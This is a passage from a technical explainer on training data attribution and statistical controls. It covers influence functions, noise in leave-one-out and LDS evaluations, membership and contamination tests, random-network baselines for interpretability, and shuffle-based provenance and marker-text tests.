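- H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. It converts the loss of z's pull into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions that the rest of the data holds firmly in place. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the effect as favoring specific influence over directions that broadly disturb the model.
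- ∇L(test), which converts the change in the parameters into a change in the test loss.
- 1/N, the weight of one example in the training set.

A positive score means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z helped the model.

For example, if a one-parameter model is trained to predict ten numbers with the least squared error, the parameter will settle on their average. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14, the formula predicts that removing the 14 would move the parameter to 5 + (5 − 14)/10 = 4.1. Retraining on the other nine numbers would actually move it to 4, their average. The formula is slightly off because it extrapolates from a tiny reduction in the 14's weight in the training data to its complete removal.

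### Two copies of one document

"Without z" can refer to several different models. Suppose documents A and B are identical and state a fact. A model trained on at least one of them gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90, and a model trained on neither gives it 0.10. If another document contradicts the fact, the model gives each answer a probability of 0.45.

| Reference | Probability of the correct answer | Effect |
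|---|---|---|
| All the data except A | 0.90 | 0 |
| All the data except A and B | 0.10 | 0.80 for the pair |
| Random halves of the data that lack A | 0.50 on average | 0.40 for A |
| Random 90% subsets that lack A | 0.82 on average | 0.08 for A |
| All the data, with A replaced by a contradiction | 0.45 | 0.45 for A |

Removing either copy alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both does. Averaging over random halves gives each copy 0.40, as Shapley values would. With larger subsets, each copy gets less credit because the other is more likely to be present. As with the reprinted article, the zero in the first row is correct for a publisher who asks only about its own copy. It would mislead a developer who wants the model to forget the fact, because adding the two zeros gives a prediction that removing both copies would not change the answer.

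Most methods predict the effect of removing a group of training data by adding up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared these sums with models that predict a group's effect directly and allow for interactions. In a task with twelve groups, the direct predictions correlated at 0.164 with the retraining results, compared with 0.031 for the sums.

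Replacing an example is a different intervention from deleting it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influential examples. If a model's behavior affects which data it trains on next, the reference must also specify whether the later data stay the same. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats the change in later data as part of the effect.

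Real training data contain many paraphrases of the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 documents, and measured what share of a fact's documents each of several attribution methods ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, which compresses the gradients, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian so that the influence formula works for large networks.

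Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to dilution within each document. The gradient of the usual loss on a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned the fact so well that p is 0.99, the token that states it keeps only 1% of its weight, and averaging over the document dilutes it further with irrelevant tokens. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

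However, a low score for one of 50 paraphrases may be correct if the reference is all the data except that document. A method does well on the benchmark by finding every document that states the fact, which suits the removal of a whole group. The retraining test used a different dataset but also removed groups. Deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining lowered accuracy by 8% with the original TRAK scores and by 40% with the factor removed from them. This is good evidence that the new scores find influential groups, but not that they predict the effect of removing one document.

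### What influence functions approximate in a neural network

Bae and colleagues investigated why influence functions often fail to predict leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without one example. They found five causes, three of which change the question:

- The formula describes a small adjustment to the trained model, whereas retraining usually starts again from random parameters.
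- Researchers add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, which has the same effect as penalizing any movement away from the trained parameters.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training without z therefore also improves the model's fit to everything else, which is a nuisance difference.

The other two causes, extrapolating from a small change in weight and approximating H⁻¹, are true errors. For most networks they were at least ten times smaller.

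Influence functions therefore approximate a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimize

mismatch with the trained model's predictions − (1/N) × loss on z + penalty for moving the parameters

The first term covers the whole training set. The PBRF thus describes a model that has partly unlearned z but otherwise behaves as much like the original as possible. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the researchers compared influence scores with three references:

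| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Further training from the final model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These rank correlations are across only 20 deleted examples, so values between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily arise by chance. The correlation with the PBRF is above that range in every network.

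Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples. That is reasonable, but the PBRF does not show a publisher what the model would have been like if the developer had never used an article. Later work has adopted the PBRF as the target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets its scores as estimates of the PBRF, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its scores for groups against the PBRF instead of retraining, though a method can do well on such an evaluation and still predict retraining badly.

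### Retraining as a random process

Retraining gives a different model each time, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions of models trained with and without an example. The example's influence can be measured as the change in the average output, the change in its variance, or a distance between the two distributions. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions much less consistent between runs, an effect that comparing averages would miss.

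They argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than unsuitable. Suppose removing a document raises a loss by 0.001, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.0005, half its size, would take 800 independent runs with the document and 800 without it.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-2 small. They took 1,024 training sequences and removed 50 of them one at a time, repeating the process with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order, which cancels some of the noise. After averaging over seeds, the rank correlation between influence scores and measured effects was 0.365 for the existing method LoGRA and 0.397 for their own. Both are well above the near-zero values Bae and colleagues found, but still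 modest. Some noise probably remained even after 50 seeds, and removing one sequence from 1,024 has a far larger effect than removing one from billions.

Most studies use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a test with larger effects. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, each often half the full set. They predict each model's output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset, then calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

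Noise lowers this score too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use the relationship

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. Their estimates of λ imply the following limits for a method that predicts the average output perfectly:

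| Model and data | λ | Highest possible correlation, 1 run | Highest possible correlation, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The formula applies to ordinary correlations, but rank correlations behave similarly here. On GPT-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models reached a correlation of 0.464 with five runs per subset. Correcting for noise raises that only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the influence scores. For the image classifier, a low correlation could be largely due to noise.

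### Scores that follow one training run

*MAGIC* (2025) calculates influence by differentiating through every step of an actual training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the result measures how an output responds to a tiny change in each example's weight, so one calculation yields a prediction for every possible subset. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared it with three cheaper methods by retraining GPT-2 400 times on Wikipedia text:

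| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The EK-FAC result is lower than the 0.464 reported by Vary and colleagues, perhaps partly because they averaged over several models and runs.

MAGIC's near-perfect score did not hold over a full training run in *MathaMAGICal*. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and scored blocks of 512 tokens. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their growth fixed this, but the LDS was then only 0.17 to 0.22, which is indistinguishable from chance with 12 subsets per run. Over windows of 100 steps, the larger model's LDS was 0.86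 to 0.99.

The other limit is that the rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlation between the old and new scores for the same blocks ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. MAGIC's reference is the same run with slightly different data, which suits an auditor studying one existing model, but a developer choosing data for the next model needs effects that hold across runs. Averaging over many runs might produce a stable ranking, but most of these results came from a single seed.

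Patterns across whole categories of data did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were about equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, so Lee and colleagues tested each category's overall benefit by deleting it and continuing training.

Deleting a group of examples also means fewer training steps if the number of passes through the data stays fixed, as Li and colleagues point out, so the retrained model differs from the reference in more than its data. When they deleted the 10% of examples their method ranked highest, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 7.87 compared with training on all the data. Some of that increase may be due to the shorter training.

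Lee and colleagues avoided this by comparing each deletion with the removal of an equal amount of random data, using the same number of steps. After random removal, the model solved an average of 148 of 200 test problems. It solved 126 without the arithmetic facts and none without the worked examples, although the worked examples also shared the test's format. Removing web text raised the number solved by 15 but also increased the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%, a difference that matching the number of steps did not remove.

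### Normalizing for examples that influence everything

Some training examples get high influence scores for almost every output. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, explain that these are often mislabeled or unusual examples with large gradients, which reveal little about any particular prediction. A method called RelatIF corrects for this by dividing each score by the size of the parameter change that removing the example would cause. In an invented case:

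| Training example | Size of parameter change | Effect on this answer | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled document | 10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Document on the subject | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The normalized ranking is more useful to someone who wants to know where this answer came from. But removing the mislabeled document would change the answer two and a half times as much. In effect, normalization changes the reference from removing each example to reducing its weight by whatever amount moves the parameters a fixed distance. The scores therefore no longer predict the effect of deleting an example, nor do their sums predict the effect of deleting a group. TrackStar also normalizes gradients, which may contribute to its low LDS, though Quirke and colleagues link that result to compression.

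Normalization can also lower the rank of examples that an auditor most needs to see. In the training data of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, Li and colleagues found a conversation in which the assistant raises safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and then writes the discriminatory monologue the user requested. Two unnormalized methods ranked it as the most influential example for many requests on other sensitive subjects. A search for similar text missed it because it had little in common with those requests on the surface. If the example's influence is really that broad, dividing its score by the size of its parameter change could lower its rank for all of them.

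## Checks that need no retrained model

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, and its developer will rarely retrain a large one to answer a question about one document. An auditor can still run the detector on a negative control, a case known to lack the effect. If it detects the effect there too, its other detections are weak evidence. Sometimes the auditor can also build a reference distribution without a second model by using randomness introduced into the data before training, such as a shuffled order.

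### Finding members without looking at the model

A membership test should get its evidence from the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, checked this by taking the model away. They built simple classifiers that see only the documents, and ran them on eight datasets that other researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. If members and non-members differed only in membership, these classifiers would do no better than chance. On all eight datasets they scored higher than the best published attack, which did query a model:

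| Test set | How members and non-members differ | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 or after 2022 | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Older books or books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Articles from before March 2020 or after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
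| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 or from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 or from that month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Papers from February or March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Original English captions or translated ones | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
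| Project Gutenberg | Books added to the site before or after February 2019 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, a rule that labels a passage a member if it mentions no date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members, and a classifier that counts words identified 94.7%. On the full arXiv papers, labeling a paper a member if it cites nothing from 2022 or later identified 10.6% of members with no false positives.

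Some of the datasets' creators had tried to remove such differences. The Gutenberg set includes only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the site had changed the ending of links in its file headers from ".htm" to ".html". Even without the headers, the text of the books was enough to identify 16.6% of members. The LAION-MI captions were chosen to be hard to tell apart on average, but a few members still contained stray Cyrillic letters, which a program translating into English hardly ever produces. Such cases matter most when the test must produce few false positives, because it then flags only the most extreme documents.

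Das and colleagues conclude that current attacks are unreliable for detecting copyrighted training data. The control supports this but does not prove that the attacks extract nothing from the model. The word-counting classifiers learned from labeled members and non-members, an advantage that most attacks lack. Even so, they beat the attacks by less than one percentage point on three of the datasets. An attack could get some of its score from the dates and some from the model, and tests on these datasets cannot separate the two. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers divided the data at random, such as those trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set.

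### Replacing the model with one that trained on other data

An auditor who has no random split can keep the suspect data and the detector, and swap the model. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) does this to find out whether a given table was part of a tabular foundation model's training data. Such a model reads a table with known answers, such as past loan applications and whether the borrowers repaid, and predicts the answers for new rows.

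Their detector gives the model many altered versions of the table and combines up to 678 features of its responses. One alteration copies the rows to predict into the examples with the wrong answers attached. A model that has memorized the table may still give the right answers. The control is TabPFN-2.5, which was trained only on synthetic tables and therefore on none of the suspect ones. The researchers reran the whole procedure on it with the same tables and the same "member" and "non-member" labels. If the AUC on the control differs from 0.5 by more than sampling error, the member tables must themselves differ from the non-member tables.

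The researchers tested two kinds of audit. An outside auditor has only non-members to compare with and looks for tables that stand out, while a developer knows the members and can train a classifier on them. These are the AUCs, using the developer's strongest type of classifier:

| Target model | Outside auditor, target | Outside auditor, control | Developer, target | Developer, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
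| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.652 | 0.442 | 0.994 | 0.689 |
| TabDPT | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.695 | 0.611 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.497 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.560 |

The control changes the conclusion most for TabDPT, whose AUC of 0.695 would otherwise suggest a moderate leak. More than half of that AUC's margin over chance also appears on a model that never saw the tables. With logistic regression as the classifier, the control scored slightly higher than the target (0.686 against 0.675). For SAP-RPT-1-OSS, the gap between target and control is much too large to dismiss this way.

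Wahdany and colleagues treat the difference between the target's AUC and the control's AUC as the membership signal, but this difference can mislead. In the outside audit of SAP-RPT-1-OSS, the detector's AUC on the target is 0.652, only 0.152 above chance. The difference is 0.210 because the control scored below chance.

The control also differs from the target in more than which tables it trained on. SAP-RPT-1-OSS trained on 2.18 million real tables, so it may respond differently to familiar kinds of table even if it never saw those particular ones. A similar effect appeared on held-out arXiv papers in the OLMo 2 experiment. A model of the same design trained on other real tables would be a stricter control.

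### Networks with random weights

Interpretability researchers can make a control more easily, by randomizing the parameters of the network they are studying. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that the field often lacked a concrete null hypothesis. They cite Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 study of methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Many of these methods produced nearly the same picture after the researchers randomized all of the model's parameters. An edge detector, which uses no model, often produced a similar picture. People also notice edges, so the pictures looked like sensible explanations.

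*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, lists similar failures in most branches of the field. It reserves the name "dead salmon" for an explanation that a method returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. To guard against these, it proposes a test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and compute a score for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a classifier that reads the network's activations.
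2. Make B null networks that keep the architecture but disrupt the mechanism in question.
3. Apply the whole method to each null network and compute the same score.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If 4 of 100 null networks match or beat the trained one, p is (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), which is just under 0.05. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, however few null networks there are. Using few null networks only limits how low p can go. With 20, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is low enough for a single test at the 5% level. A researcher who tests twelve layers and divides the threshold by twelve to correct for multiple tests needs at least 239 null networks.

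The formula leaves open how to make the null networks, and each option suits a different question:

| Null network | What it keeps | What a higher score for the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights re-initialized | The architecture and the input | Training contributed something |
| Layers re-initialized, token embeddings kept | What the model learned about separate tokens | The trained layers matter, as well as the embeddings |
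| One block re-initialized | The rest of the trained network | That block contributed |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on individual neurons |
| Early checkpoint | Everything learned up to then | Later training contributed |

An unsuitable reference distribution can make the test useless. For example, an ordinary linear classifier does equally well on rotated activations, because it can rotate its weights to match. Every null network then ties with the trained one, so p is 1 whatever the trained network has learned. Rotation is an over-constrained reference for this purpose, like the shuffle of species tables that could never put species A and B on the same island.

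*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries the test on three published kinds of result, with 100 null networks each:

- **Sentiment.** A classifier that reads any layer of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, can predict whether a film review is positive much better than chance. None of the layers was significantly better than fully re-initialized copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the re-initialized copies at identifying nouns, verbs and so on.
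- **Geography.** The token embeddings of Pythia-160m already explain about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of named places. After a pass through randomized layers, about 38% remained. The trained model's final layers beat that by about 25 standard deviations.

Despite the first two results, BERT may still have learned something about sentiment and, outside the middle layers, about grammar. Individual words reveal a lot about both, and this information survives a pass through random layers. For geography, by contrast, random layers destroy some of the information in the embeddings, so trained layers that passed it along unchanged would score 45% and easily beat the null networks' 38%. Comparing the trained layers with the embeddings themselves would show whether the layers compute anything about geography.

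### Dictionaries of features from untrained models

Random networks have had the most effect on research into sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers often score these features automatically by how well a description of each one fits. One language model writes the description from examples of text that activate the feature, and a language model then uses it to predict which other texts activate the feature.

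*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to ones trained on copies of those models with random weights. Some of the copies kept the trained token embeddings. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well on automated interpretability as features from the trained models. In another control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

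A random network turns the same token into a similar pattern every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for, say, the word "river", and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. It spread more in the later layers of trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, while most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The automatic score did not capture this difference, and the researchers do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. An earlier study of one-layer models found that the scores did separate trained from random networks, which fits the larger gap Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models.

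In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and randomized part of the autoencoder. This tests whether the autoencoder needs to learn its features, not whether the model needs to learn anything. Each feature has a direction, which is the pattern it adds to the activations, and the encoder determines when the feature is active. They fixed either the directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated).

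In the paper's main comparison, the restricted autoencoders scored close to normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model. Most of the close matches come from the milder version, which is a poor stand-in for randomness because it leaves room for much of the learning it should exclude. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in the 2,304-dimensional activations of the Gemma model used in the main experiments.

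With truly fixed directions, the results vary by task. The share of variance explained by one type of autoencoder fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for editing facts in another fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, so both measures are sensitive to whether the directions are learned. But when researchers picked the single best of 73,728 features for recognizing a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, the fixed version did as well as the normal one, at 0.70. With that many features, one will often fit by luck.

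Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, as ecologists built artificial tables. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with a random baseline that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding most of their features, because it doesn't depend on which baseline is chosen. They present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

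### Why beating a random network proves little

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls its own test a low bar. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so a significant result does not show that a particular explanation is right. The paper illustrates this with a tiny model in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is. With everything outside the proposed explanation set to 0, "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all predict the output perfectly. A random network would seldom fit any of these explanations as well, so all three could pass the test.

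A different experiment can separate the explanations. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1 by hand, the model outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B by hand refutes the explanation that mentions only A. It is obvious which interventions to try in this model, but usually not in a large network with many overlapping pathways, and more null networks would not help identify them.

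### The published order of a dataset

All these controls depend on somebody's judgment of what a case without the effect looks like. That judgment is unnecessary if the real data came from a random process simple enough to repeat. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used this idea to test whether a model had trained on a public benchmark, which would make its score on that benchmark misleading.

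Suppose the 1,000 questions of a benchmark appear online in an arbitrary order. An auditor joins them into one long text in the published order and computes the log-probability the model assigns to it, then does the same for 99 random reshuffles. If the model was not trained on the file, all 100 orders are equally likely to rank first, so the published one has a 1% chance. If the model was trained on the file, it may have learned which question follows which, and the published order will tend to rank near the top.

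This reference is exact because it requires no assumptions about the model. A model may strongly favor some orders, such as those that put similar questions side by side, but the published order is no more likely than a reshuffled one to be among them. Topic, difficulty and date cannot bias the comparison, since every order contains the same questions. The false-positive rate also applies to the one model under test. Zhang and colleagues objected that outsiders running ordinary membership tests average over other documents when they should average over other training runs. The auditor needs neither average here, because the probability comes from the shuffle.

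The test assumes that the questions are exchangeable, which means that every order was equally likely before publication. A file sorted by subject, or one with numbered questions, breaks this assumption, and a competent model might then assign the published order a higher probability even if it never trained on the file. Oren and colleagues checked for such cases with negative controls. One control, BioMedLM, was trained only on biomedical papers and gave no significant result on any of the seven benchmarks they tested whole. On MMLU, a widely used collection of 57 tests, they set aside 14 because the method flagged either BioMedLM or a GPT-2 model, neither of which could have trained on MMLU. About a quarter of MMLU's tests therefore seem to violate the assumption. Dataset creators could guarantee exchangeability by shuffling their files before release, and could announce that they had done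 so.

With 99 reshuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to split the file into about 50 pieces, compare the published order with the average reshuffle within each piece, and test whether the average difference is above zero. This test can produce far smaller p-values, but they are only approximately correct and depend on having enough pieces.

To measure the test's power, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten shuffled benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions. The test missed the three benchmarks that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. All seven that appeared 10 to 100 times had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a second experiment, the test began to detect benchmarks at around four copies.

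They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. Apart from mild signs that two models had trained on MMLU, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. They advise caution because one such result among so many tests is only marginally significant. A high p-value is even harder to interpret, because a model that trained on the questions in a different order, or on the web pages used to write them, would also pass the test.

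*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to benchmarks in many languages and reported contamination in every model it examined except the base version of Gemma. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral all had p-values below 0.001 on several benchmarks. The base model's result is some evidence that models don't favor the published orders unless they have seen them. But given what happened with MMLU, a model known to predate the benchmarks would be a better control.

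### The shuffled order of training

Developers usually shuffle their training data, which gives them an exact reference distribution. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use it in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to test whether someone has built a product on another developer's model. Language models retain more from the texts they saw late in training than from those they saw early, and some of this pattern survives further training.

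The developer takes a sample of the training texts, computes the probability of each under the suspect model, and calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order. If the suspect model is unrelated, the correlation should be zero except for sampling error, even if it trained on exactly the same texts in another order. The test requires that the developer shuffled the data, because if easy texts came last, even an unrelated model would show a correlation. If training had several stages, the test must use texts from a single stage.

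The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but an exact reference makes them usable. With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 texts gives a result one standard error from zero, which could easily be chance. A million texts give ten standard errors and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Large samples don't cause false alarms here, because the null model is the same shuffle that the developer carried out. In ecology, large tables did cause them, because the null model never quite matched nature.

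Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text, so avoiding detection this way would have meant making the model much worse. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training. It seems to have been trained on the version of the Pile that still contains duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

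Subtracting a second model's log-probabilities, as in the reference-model attacks on single documents, removes differences in how hard texts are to predict and cuts the number of queries about tenfold. The best choice was a model trained on almost the same data in a different order. The second model must be independent of the developer's training run, because otherwise both models carry the trace of the training order and the subtraction may cancel it.

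The test is much weaker if the developer has only some text that the suspect model wrote. Counting phrases shared with different parts of the training data needed several hundred thousand tokens to give consistently low p-values, far more than a typical social media account contains. A version that works with a few hundred tokens requires retraining the last part of the original model on reshuffled data.

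### Marker texts and copyright

Most authors and publishers have no shuffled file and no record of anyone's training order, but they can create the randomness before they publish. A publisher could write 1,000 interchangeable sentences, draw one at random and print only that one. If a model later gives the printed sentence a higher probability than any of the other 999, the p-value is 1/1,000, for the same reason as in the order test. Oren and colleagues describe a similar measure, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019, that compares a target sequence with random ones. The p-value is exact only if the publisher drew the printed text at random from the same set it is compared with, because any model would give a well-written sentence a higher probability than random strings of words.

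Oren and colleagues in effect tested markers of this kind, because they shuffled their benchmarks at random before inserting them. They could not detect a benchmark inserted only once, which suggests that one marker on one web page would be hard to detect. A publisher could instead spread many small random choices over a collection and test them together, since no single choice would be convincing on its own. Suppose each of 500 articles has a sentence with two equally good wordings, and the publisher flips a coin to decide which to print. A model that never saw the articles should favor the printed wording in about 250 of them. If it favors the printed wording in 280, the p-value is about 0.004.

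Kuditipudi and colleagues mention a related method for developers, who can train their own model to memorize a random string and later check whether a suspect model has memorized it too. This is effective, but the developer has to alter the model.

In a copyright dispute, the main advantage of such evidence is that the other side can verify its false-positive rate from the record of the random draw. The membership attacks that Das and colleagues examined lack this advantage. But the publisher must have made the draw before the model was trained, which rules out anything already in print unless its order happens to be arbitrary. A developer's filters might also remove the markers. A low p-value would show only that the printed version influenced the model, not that the developer copied it from the publisher's own site, since a reprint would have the same wording.

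Developers could provide better evidence from their own records, but Kuditipudi and colleagues expect many to withhold training data for fear of copyright claims. They suggest that a developer disclose the order of only one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An outsider could then verify which training run a model came from, but not whether that run included a particular publisher's work.
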